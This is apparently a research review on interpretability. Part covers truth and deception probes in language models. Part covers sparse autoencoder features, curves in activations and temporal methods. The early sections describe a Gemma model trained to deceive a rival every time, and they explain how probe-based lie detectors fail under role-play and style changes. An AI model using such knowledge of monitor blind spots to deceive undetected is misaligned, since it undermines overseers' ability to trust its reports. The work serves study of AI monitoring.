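Lampinen and colleagues fitted their probe on examples from the first two settings. Those examples distinguish truth from the requested answer but not from what the role accepts. In the chakras conversation, the probe scored the false answers higher, as it would if its direction represented the role's view. This reading also explains why the margin swung during the argument, why stories had little effect, and why generic questions did not shift, since a spiritual teacher can still accept ordinary science. The researchers favour role-play over changed beliefs as the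 explanation.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly such an ambiguity can mislead. In a game, a model is given a secret value of 0 or 1 and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. On ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe fitted there could be detecting either. On rival trials, they are always opposites, so a probe with an AUC of A for the true value has an AUC of 1 − A for the prescribed answer.

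Jayabahu trained a Gemma 2 model until it deceived the rival every time. On rival trials, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe, fitted on both kinds of trials, recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations. The new probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have been reading a retained copy of the secret value, which the prompt states. The result still shows that a reversed score isn't evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

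### Testing probes on other roles

Something similar happens with more natural roles. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) asked three models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. It collected each model's false answers in character and its true answers as an ordinary assistant. In one test, each answer kept its original instructions, so a probe could succeed by detecting them. In a harder test, the true and false answers both came after the character's instructions.

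They also tested whether probes can distinguish a true answer from one that follows the user's instructions. For example, the user might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers are a correct one in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUCs for three existing probes and the researchers' own in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Original instructions | Character's instructions for both answers | Truth against obedience |
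|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last probe differs from the first mainly in its extra questions, where the model is told to give the wrong answer but the labels still match the truth. It never scored below 0.900 in the character tests on any of the three models. So a direction that ranks true answers above false ones can keep doing so when the model changes role, including in the Gemma model that Lampinen and colleagues studied. This supports the view that their probe was a poor measure of truth.

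However, the extra questions resemble the opposite-day control, which didn't prevent the reversal. Von Klinski and colleagues also used negated statements and read the activation at the end of the answer, which may have helped. Their characters came from a single instruction, and they didn't test long conversations in which a role develops gradually. It is unknown whether their probe would still work in the chakras conversation.

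Role-play doesn't always move a truth direction much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 play historical characters such as Darwin. They took statements that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an ether, and scored them on a scale where the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores by only 0.05. Instructions and biographical examples also had little effect. For comparison, they tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly more broadly. This raised the scores of false claims that deny or defend historical atrocities by 0.28.

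The models' behaviour fits these scores. When challenged, the model trained to play a character defended its false claims 14% of the time, and the misaligned model did so 56% of the time. These results count against the idea that a truth probe always follows the role the model is currently playing. They don't contradict the reversal in Gemma, because Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model a character, not a long record of its own claims on the topic.

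A fixed probe could also fail because the model encodes truth along different directions in different contexts. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the difference between activations for true and false answers, with and without a relevant passage. In four models, the two differences were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in middle layers, but never fully aligned. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that on factual recall tasks, directions fitted with and without an instruction to judge correctness were also nearly perpendicular. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a related hypothesis that some truth directions work across many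 subjects and others only within one.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

Researchers could fit a probe on conversations in which the truth and the role's view disagree, then test it on new topics and roles. If one fixed direction still ranked true answers higher, the original probe was a poor measure of truth. If probes worked only when refitted within each conversation, the direction carrying the information had changed. Researchers could also test whether the original direction represents "right for the present role" by predicting its scores from what each new role accepts, including beliefs the role keeps private. If the predictions held, that description would fit the direction throughout, much as "the surrounding text is in Commonwealth English" described a neuron whose activity depends on context.

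It is harder to show that a direction's meaning has really changed, because the direction would have to track different things at different times, with no single description covering both, and the model's later computations would have to use it differently too. Refitting a probe can also mislead researchers. In one version of Jayabahu's game, a probe refitted for a new prompt and one fitted on an older prompt both classified the ally trials perfectly, but on rival trials the refitted probe's AUC for truth was 0.080 and the older probe's was 0.986. Researchers need to compare fixed and refitted probes before deciding that the model itself has changed.

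The existing evidence best supports the role-based reading of the direction in Gemma. If that reading is right, the probe is also a poor measure of truth, so the two explanations are compatible, and neither requires the direction's meaning to have changed.

Nobody has yet tested whether this direction causes anything. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured it after the answer, and that the steering experiment used activations at a different position. They also studied few conversations and few concepts, couldn't rule out that asking a question changes the role, and didn't identify the mechanism. A causal test could find little effect. In Jayabahu's fully deceptive Gemma model, the truth could be read perfectly from one direction, but steering with it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

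### What this means for lie detectors

Some researchers hope to use probes as lie detectors that monitor a model's activations while it answers. Because of the reversal in Gemma, such a monitor could rate a false claim about chakras as factual late in a conversation. Testing the monitor on general knowledge at that point wouldn't reveal the fault, because the probe still ranked answers to generic questions correctly.

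Finding the direction without labelled answers doesn't solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction that gives consistent results for the "yes" and "no" answers to a question. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly when no long conversation came first. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on generic questions.

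What a lie detector should detect also depends on its purpose. If a lie is a statement that contradicts what the speaker accepts, a model playing a sincere flat-earther isn't lying when it says the Earth is flat, and a probe that tracks the role's view may be right not to flag the statement. Von Klinski and colleagues instead count any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's view as a lie, because a false claim can harm users whatever role the model is playing. A probe can't satisfy both definitions when the role and the assistant disagree.

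Training probes on more varied examples helps. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes on Gemma 3 models failed when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on several styles reached average AUCs of about 0.98 on new styles. But *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe that is nearly perfect on familiar data can fall below chance elsewhere. Researchers can also only add the variations they have thought of. In Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions almost perfectly, yet its AUC was only 0.171 when true and false answers both followed a character's instructions.

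## Whether features are the units a network works with

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations usually produce different lists of latents, even when both reconstruct the activations well. If a model computes with particular features, some lists should be closer to those features than others. If it doesn't, part of the context-dependence in the earlier experiments could come from how researchers divided up the activations.

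In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a list of units canonical if it has no equally good alternative (unique), leaves no feature out (complete) and contains only units that can't be divided further (atomic).

### How a dictionary changes as it grows

A larger dictionary can change the entries of a smaller one as well as add new ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the old entries can change.

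| Change | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | One latent for punctuation | Latents for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation |
| Absorption | One latent for women's names | A latent for "Lily", and a latent for women's names that is inactive on "Lily" |
| Composition | One latent for "blue" and one for "square" | One latent for "blue square" |

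All three can reduce the number of active latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, but two have to be active for each one. If there are instead nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active.

The L1 penalty also favours the combinations. If the direction for "blue" is (1, 0) and the direction for "square" is (0, 1), a blue square has the activation (1, 1). Two separate latents reconstruct it with strengths of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the single latent because its penalty is lower, even though the model in this example handles colour and shape separately.

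Absorption works the same way. If (1, 0) stands for women's names and (0, 1) for whatever is particular to "Lily", a single latent that combines the two directions can rebuild "Lily", so the general latent can stay inactive. Bussmann and colleagues found this in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". Its counterpart in a dictionary of 1,000 was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. Someone relying on the general latent could wrongly conclude that the model didn't treat "Lily" as a female name.

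### Testing whether latents are complete and atomic

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added latents from larger sparse autoencoders to smaller ones, a method they call stitching. They used eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it supplies information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If adding it raises the error, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and the reconstruction includes it twice.

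In GPT-2, the new latents that helped were mostly those whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. One of them, which responds to "make sure", appears in the dictionary of 1,536 latents but has no counterpart in the dictionary of 768. The smaller dictionary's squared error exceeds the larger one's by 0.77 where this latent is active and by 0.48 where it is inactive. Some of the smaller dictionary's error therefore comes from missing features rather than imprecise ones.

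To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the directions of 49,152 latents instead of on the model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 directions and used an average of four to rebuild each latent's direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts labelled as scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the latent for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The meta-SAE's directions closely resembled latents from ordinary dictionaries of about the same size.

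GPT-4o-mini then used the labels of a latent's parts to pick the matching latent from five options, and was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough resemblance would often have been enough. The meta-SAE also accounted for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so the rest could include something specific to Einstein. The result shows that large dictionaries contain many overlapping combinations, but not that the model lacks a feature for Einstein.

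Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the right list of features, and advise researchers to try several sizes for each task. They leave open whether canonical units exist and whether another method could find them.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training objective, and their remedy is to change it. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, has to rebuild each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include the earlier ones:

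L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the smallest group and x̂ₙ uses the whole dictionary. Suppose the smallest group includes the latent for women's names but not the one for "Lily". For the activation (1, 1), the squared error of x̂₁ is 1 if the general latent is active and 2 if it isn't. Training reduces this error, which is not part of an ordinary autoencoder's loss, and so favors keeping the general latent active on "Lily".

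The researchers trained Matryoshka autoencoders with 65,536 latents in five nested groups on a middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They measured absorption and splitting by testing whether latents could identify the first letter of a word. The table compares a Matryoshka autoencoder with an ordinary BatchTopK one, both averaging 40 active latents per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
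|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer, and the reconstructions were slightly worse. But removing the latents for one concept interfered less with classifiers for other concepts. Most scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while the scores of other autoencoders often fell.

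This is good evidence that large dictionaries can avoid absorption. But the latents in a better-organised dictionary don't necessarily have steadier effects. In Hoang and colleagues' removal experiments, a Matryoshka autoencoder's latents for countries almost never had effects in only one direction.

### The case for one right list

The strongest case for a single list comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start by assuming that a model builds every activation from a fixed set of M directions and uses at most K of them at a time:

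f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in text x. They prove that if the directions are distinct enough and the features occur in varied enough combinations, no other dictionary describes the activations exactly and as efficiently. A dictionary with fewer directions would need at least 2K of them to describe the activations for some texts.

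They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree in a field, which takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been more efficient.

The proof doesn't show that such features exist in real models, so Peng and colleagues derived predictions that they could test. If the assumption holds, even a dictionary that is too small should contain the most common features. Number the features from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the share of texts in which feature i is active. A well-trained dictionary of m latents should recover feature i if

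pᵢ ≥ C × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M)

where C is a constant. The sum in brackets measures how common the features are that don't fit into the dictionary. As m grows, this sum shrinks and the guarantee covers more features.

The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on these lists. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. By comparison, directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, matched at most 15% of the time, and usually hardly at all.

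The theory also predicts that general latents lost through splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. In the smallest dictionary, one latent for the initial letter "a" was active on 96% of the inputs beginning with "ab". Its counterpart was active on only 24% of them in the medium dictionary, which had 2,048 latents, and on 95% in the largest. The medium dictionary had separate latents that combined the letter "a" with "ab", "ap" or "as", while the largest had a latent for "a" and others for the two-letter beginnings. When the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the drop in the medium dictionary disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents.

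This could also explain the divisible latents in GPT-2. Leask and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for every dictionary size, whereas Peng and colleagues raised the limit from 32 to 128 active latents as their dictionaries grew. With a looser limit, the parts of the Einstein latent might have separated.

The experiments are less conclusive about how language models compute. An embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer uses it. A direction that keeps appearing in dictionaries of embeddings may be a stable way to describe that output even if the model doesn't compute with it. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. The two models' largest dictionaries also differed a lot. Only about 11,000 latents, or 8% of each dictionary, had closely matching activity.

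Even if the theory is right, it doesn't always determine a feature's direction. When "Lily" is active, "women's names" is active too. Let i be the general feature and j the one for "Lily". For any positive number λ,

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

Both sides give the same activation and have the two features active on the same texts. But the direction for "Lily" is aⱼ on the left and aⱼ − λaᵢ on the right, so removing "Lily" changes the activation differently on each side. The theory can therefore determine when a feature is active but leave open what ablating it should remove.

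### Latents that work in groups

Some latents are easier to understand together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of latents in GPT-2 Small and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They scored pairs of latents by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is, then linked the high-scoring pairs and examined the resulting clusters.

One cluster of latents in Gemma responds to the word "of" in descriptions of quantity. One latent is active in every case, and others respond to phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". When the latents for "some of" and "all of" are both active, their relative strengths indicate the quantity. The "some of" latent is stronger for "many of", and the "all of" latent is stronger for "almost all of". The labels are accurate, but a list of the active ones would not distinguish these two phrases.

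Clarke and colleagues picked this example after searching clusters of five to seven latents for clusters that made sense, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Clusters became smaller and rarer as dictionaries grew, and most latents in them still made sense individually. Another dictionary for the same layer, which averaged 22 active latents instead of about 80, also divided the quantities into more distinct categories. Some groups may therefore result from a coarse dictionary rather than being units of the model.

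Weekdays are a better candidate for a unit with more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), report that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. A circle needs two coordinates. If Monday is day 0, day k can have the coordinates

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate alone doesn't distinguish them. The second is different for every day but puts the days out of order, with Monday (0) between Thursday (0.43) and Friday (−0.43). Using both coordinates, a model could add two days to Monday by rotating its point two sevenths of the way around the circle, and it would need no special rule to go from Sunday to Monday.

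The researchers studied this with 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. They present the circles as units of computation for such problems. But GPT-2 also has the circles and does very badly on both tasks, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can use it to calculate.

### How dictionaries cover curves

Researchers have since found many other curved arrangements. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such arrangements in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for concepts including years, ages, temperatures and colours. They call them manifolds, a mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces, though they note that real activations may not meet the strict definition. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such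 as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, which is evidence that the model uses the arrangement.

A dictionary can cover a curve in three ways:

- **Capture:** the same few latents are active along the whole curve, and their strengths work like coordinates.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own stretch, as if every weekday had a separate latent.
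- **Dilution:** many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group describes the whole curve.

In tests with artificial data, the result depended on how many latents could be active at once. Too few led to shattering, too many led to dilution, and a number in between led to capture. The researchers also trained five types of sparse autoencoder, including Matryoshka, on Llama and mostly found dilution. Rebuilding a curve well took far more latents than the curve has dimensions.

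In most dictionaries, some latents responded to the last digit of a calendar year and others to its decade. "1984" could activate one latent for years ending in 4 and another for the 1980s. Both labels would be right, but neither would show that the model places years along a curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with one such latent often works badly because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. They also point out that the same curve can be divided in many equally good ways, which would explain why repeated training runs produce different latents.

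To find the latents that belong to one curve, the researchers compared five measures of similarity on three known examples. Comparing the latents' directions worked poorly. Measures of joint activity worked better, including one that also detects latents that tend not to be active together. This measure helps with shattered curves, where at most one or two latents are active at any point. It recovered groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one for degrees of measurement error in scientific texts. However, the comparison used only nine latents, and the researchers call the method a workaround because many latents respond to several things at once.

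Peng and colleagues argue instead that ordinary one-dimensional features can produce such curves if their strengths vary together, and they rebuilt curves for dates and colours from small sets of latents. A circle in the activations is therefore compatible with both views. One could distinguish them by testing whether later layers respond to the separate latents or to the position on the circle.

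### Whether everything is a direction

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, argues in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that researchers often slide from a weak claim to a strong one. The weak claim is that networks represent some or many features as directions, and the strong claim extends this to all or nearly all features. Smith considers the weak claim well supported, but thinks finding more directions does little to establish the strong one.

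Another assumption is that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. Smith gives the counterexample of a program that repeats a step and counts the repetitions. The counter is an explicit number with a clear function, but it needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so only someone who knows how the program works can say what it is for. A network could contain directions like this, and the usual method of reading the examples that activate a latent most strongly would not explain them.

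Smith noticed a related problem when examining how small models handle relative clauses. Several latents worked as markers of singular or plural nouns in that task, but their strongest examples across the dataset suggested narrower roles. (Whether a part's meaning consists in its use is a larger question, which philosophers of language dispute.)

If the strong claim and the assumption about meaning were both true, a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe the whole model. Researchers could then look for danger by checking the entries one by one. Smith objects that a model may have knowledge or goals that no entry describes.

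This objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if one of its parts stands for it, as a spreadsheet cell can stand for a price, and tacitly if its behaviour reflects the information but no part stands for it. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many possible continuations favoured it. The program records the choice explicitly, but the reasons may be spread over the entire search.

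Dennett also gives a reason to think that some knowledge must be tacit. If a chess player looks up an inner rule for how knights move, something in the player still has to apply the rule. If applying a rule always required looking up another one, the process would never end. At some point, the system must simply be built to behave correctly.

The distinction affects how to interpret gaps in a dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could name London boroughs for which its largest dictionary had no latents. If the strong claim is right, the model has directions for these boroughs that a larger dictionary would find, but if its knowledge of them is tacit, a dictionary of any size might have no latents for them. Smith's chess example shows only that a system can work this way. Smith doesn't claim that language models contain a search like AlphaZero's, and researchers would still have to show that a language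 model's knowledge is tacit.

### Replies to Smith

One reader commented that no existing experiment could show whether the strong claim is false or is true but involves features people can't understand. Smith replied that a counterexample would be a structure that has a clear function in the model but doesn't break down into directions with their own functions, and named the circles for weekdays as a candidate. A defender could answer that the whole circle is one feature, and Smith accepts that loosening the definition of "feature" in this way can save the claim. But if any structure that does something counts as a feature, the claim no longer predicts what researchers will find.

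Another reader asked whether MLP blocks were already a counterexample, since they are nonlinear. They are not if the strong claim allows nonlinear steps between features, which it can, because a neuron can apply a nonlinear function to inputs that are themselves directions. Smith added that if this view is right, anything in an MLP that doesn't fit it would have to behave like noise. The reader worried that the more of the model's computation happens in these nonlinear steps, the less a list of directions explains.

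A third comment gave a reason to expect directions. A simple classifier makes a yes-or-no decision by dividing the activation space in two, and only the direction perpendicular to the boundary affects the decision. Keeping several pieces of information in separate directions also helps when the model has to combine them freely. Smith agreed that there are such theoretical reasons but considered the question empirical. The argument gives less reason to expect single directions when a model doesn't have to make a sharp decision, for example when it represents years as positions on a curve.

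Smith wrote in the same discussion that the strong claim seems to imply that well-tuned autoencoders should converge on a set of true features, but knew of no evidence of such convergence even in toy models. The recurring directions that Peng and colleagues found are now evidence of partial convergence, at least in embeddings. They don't rebut the argument about tacit representation, because a dictionary can rebuild an activation perfectly without showing how the model produced it or how later layers use it. In a later review of the essay, Smith called the strong hypothesis wrong, at least in versions where every feature has its own understandable meaning. Smith found it more defensible, though still doubtful, that models represent information internally mainly as directions, whatever those directions mean.

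### Single neurons and populations in the brain

Neuroscientists can similarly explain the brain through single neurons or through the joint activity of many. A neuron's tuning curve shows how strongly the neuron responds to each value of a stimulus property, such as the angle of a line. On a population account, no single neuron carries the exact value, and the rest of the brain can recover it only from the overlapping responses of many neurons.

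Bhalla and colleagues compare their latents for years to such neurons. Each latent responds most strongly to particular years, and a list of those years would be accurate. But the positions of 1999 and 2000 on the curve show that the two years are next to each other, while a list of latents for digits and decades doesn't, because the years share neither a last digit nor a decade.

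## Methods that use the preceding text to explain an activation

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each token's activation separately, and its training treats two neighbouring tokens like two tokens from unrelated texts. But neighbouring tokens usually share a topic, a speaker and a style. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary sparse autoencoders describe this shared context badly because of an assumption implicit in their training objective.

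### What the training objective assumes

For a whole text, the loss adds up the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty at every token:

L = sum over all tokens t of [‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λSₜ]

Here Sₜ is the total strength of the latents at token t. Lubana and colleagues interpret minimising this loss as Bayesian inference, which means looking for the latents that are most probable given the activations. By Bayes' rule,

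−log P(latents, given activations) = −log P(activations, given latents) − log P(latents) + constant

The reconstruction error corresponds to the first term on the right and the penalty to the second. The penalty therefore amounts to a prior, an assumption about which latents are likely before anyone has looked at the activations:

P(latents) is proportional to exp(−λS₁) × exp(−λS₂) × … × exp(−λS_T)

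This joint probability is a product with one factor per token, so the tokens are independent. Because the factors also have the same form, the expected sparsity of the latents under the prior is the same at the start of a text as at the end.

For example, the penalty is 10λ whether one coffee latent stays active at strength 1 for ten tokens or ten unrelated latents are each active at that strength for one token, so it does not favour the steadier description.

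Other kinds of sparse autoencoder make similar assumptions. TopK allows the same number of active latents at every token. BatchTopK fixes only the average number, so it can use more latents for some tokens than for others, but its prior still puts that number in the same range at every position.

### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues compared this prior with activations from two open models, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They first estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position. To do this, they took the activations at the same position in many texts and computed a quantity that simplifies to

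dimension = 1 / (average of cos² over all pairs of different texts)

If the activations all point the same way, the dimension is 1. If they spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the average squared cosine is 0.01 and the dimension is 100. The estimate rose steadily from the start of each text to the end, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the tokens' activations within each text.

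They treat the estimate as a rough guide to how many concepts an activation contains, and conclude that later activations need more latents. However, the formula compares activations from different texts, so it measures how much activations vary at a given position. If every activation contained 20 concepts, but later ones drew them from a wider range, the estimate would still rise. Greater variety challenges the prior less, because a large dictionary can cover more concepts without using more latents per token.

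The researchers also tested how much of an activation they could rebuild by combining the activations of earlier tokens. With 500 earlier tokens, the best combination accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Gemma's activations have 2,304 entries, so 500 random directions would account for about 22% on average. The much higher share is good evidence that an activation isn't independent of the earlier ones. But finding the best combination requires knowing the current activation, so this method can't predict it in advance.

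### Why nearby activations can receive different latents

In an earlier version of the paper, Lubana and colleagues consider activations that lie on a smooth surface. The autoencoder has a sparsity budget, which limits how many latents it can use at once. They prove that if this budget doesn't exceed the number of independent ways the activations can vary around a point, an accurate autoencoder must use different sets of latents for some activations close to that point.

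Suppose only one latent can be active, and the activations near (1, 1) can vary in both coordinates. A latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct both (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.1) at different strengths, but (1.1, 0.9) needs a latent with another direction. These activations are close together, but a list of active latents makes them look unrelated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a general one, may result from this.

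The rising dimension estimate doesn't show that real budgets are too small in the proof's sense, because it measures the spread across whole collections of texts, while the proof is about variation around a single point. Stronger support comes from the earlier research on curves, where too small a budget also led to separate latents for neighbouring stretches of a curve in artificial data.

### Separating the predictable part from the new part

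Lubana and colleagues propose dividing each activation into a part that the earlier text accounts for and a part that is new. They first called the method Temporal Feature Analysis. (The published paper calls it a "Temporal SAE", a name that other researchers use for a different method.) It has four steps:

1. An encoder converts the current activation and all earlier ones into codes, which are lists of strengths.
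2. An attention layer compares the current code with each earlier code and converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one.
3. The weighted average of the earlier codes, decoded back into an activation, is the predictable part, xₚ.
4. A sparse encoder describes the remainder, x − xₚ, with a few latents. Their decoded sum is the new part, xₙ.

Training minimises

‖x − xₚ − xₙ‖² + λR

where R is a sparsity penalty on the new part only, so the predictable part can use as many directions as it needs. The prior now assumes only that what is new at each token is independent of what was new before. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even this may be false.

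In a simplified example, the first coordinate of an activation represents the topic of coffee and the second represents negation. Two earlier tokens have the activations (2, 0) and (2, 0.4), and the current token has (2, 1). If the two earlier activations are weighted equally, the predictable part of the current activation is (2, 0.2) and the remainder is (0, 0.8). The sparse encoder then needs only a negation latent, because the predictable part already covers the topic.

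The researchers trained the method on a billion activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2. Its reconstructions explained 79% of the variance on web text, as did those of a BatchTopK autoencoder. The predictable part supplied about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 66% for the new part. The predictable part may therefore consist largely of something that changes little from token to token or even from text to text.

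### Tests on stories, ambiguous sentences and dialogue

In one test, researchers divided the activations from a story into slowly and quickly changing components with roughly equal energy. They then compared each component with the codes from different methods, using a score that is 1 when the same tokens are similar in both representations. They also drew the codes for a story and a conversation as paths in two or three dimensions and measured how winding the paths were, with lower numbers for smoother paths.

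| Measure | Ordinary sparse autoencoders | New part | Predictable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the slow component | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Agreement with the fast component | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Winding of the path, story | 87 or more | 98 | 2.8 |
| Winding of the path, conversation | 27 to 32 | 30 | 2.0 |

In the story, ordinary latents grouped tokens mainly by word, placing every "and" close together, while the predictable part grouped tokens by event. Lubana and colleagues repeated the comparison on 50 stories with abrupt scene changes, written by GPT-5. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when both came from the same event. For the dialogue test, they ran the openings of 1,000 conversations from the Ultrachat dataset through the chat version of Gemma 2, although they had trained all the methods on the version without chat training. Only the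 predictable part clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's.

The method itself partly produces these results. Neighbouring tokens have almost the same earlier text, so averages over that text will tend to change slowly. The paths of the raw activations measured 77 for the story and 25 for the conversation, nearly as winding as those of the ordinary latents, so the smoothness comes from how the method extracts the predictable part. A plain moving average of earlier activations would be a fairer baseline than a sparse autoencoder, which does no averaging.

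Another test used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to misread the grammar. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb meaning "crew" and "the old" is its subject. GPT-5 wrote 50 such sentences and 50 versions without the ambiguity, such as "The sailors man the boat". The researchers averaged the codes within each phrase and measured the cosine similarity between the verb and its subject. For the predictable part, the similarity was almost the same in both sets, at 0.47 and 0.44, but for BatchTopK it was 0.05 in one set and 0.44 in the other.

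Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable part reflects the correct grammar. But a language model reads from left to right, so its activation at "man" is the same whether or not "the boat" follows, and can't encode which reading is correct. The steady similarity fits their suggestion that the activation keeps both readings open, but a code that mostly reflects the general topic would also produce steady similarity.

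The only test that changed the model's output used the random walks among everyday words from the research on in-context representations. The predictable part showed the arrangement of the words clearly, while ordinary latents showed it partially. This is weak evidence, since simple averaging can also produce such an arrangement. The researchers then replaced the last word's code with the code for a target word. For four of the nine target words, the model's predictions changed to fit the target's neighbours. No other type of code had this effect.

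The predictable part is also harder to describe in words than a list of latents. Its codes aren't sparse, and the researchers interpret them mainly by comparing them with one another. Standard labelling methods work on the new part, whose latents have labels such as "optimism" and "slang". In a Llama layer about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable part no longer dominated the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary sparse autoencoders may suit late layers better, since those layers are mainly used to predict the next token.

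### Training latents to stay active

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the ordinary encoder and change only its training, in response to latents that mostly follow individual words. They list 58 latents for the word "the" in one public dictionary for Gemma 2.

The method reserves 20% of the dictionary for "high-level" latents, which should describe properties that persist through a text, such as topic and intention. The remaining 80% are "low-level" latents for details such as grammar and word choice. The two groups are nested as in a Matryoshka autoencoder, with the high-level latents as the smaller group.

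A further term in the loss compares neighbouring tokens. Let zᵢ be the strengths of the high-level latents at a token in text i, zᵢ′ their strengths at the previous token, and s the cosine similarity. The main part of the term is

−log [exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)) / sum over all texts j in the batch of exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′))]

The loss is low when a token's code resembles the previous token's code and differs from the codes of other texts. In a batch of two texts, the loss is 0.37 if the similarity is 0.9 within each text and 0.1 between them. If the code never changes, every similarity is 1 and the loss is 0.69, so training can't minimize the loss by keeping the same latents active everywhere.

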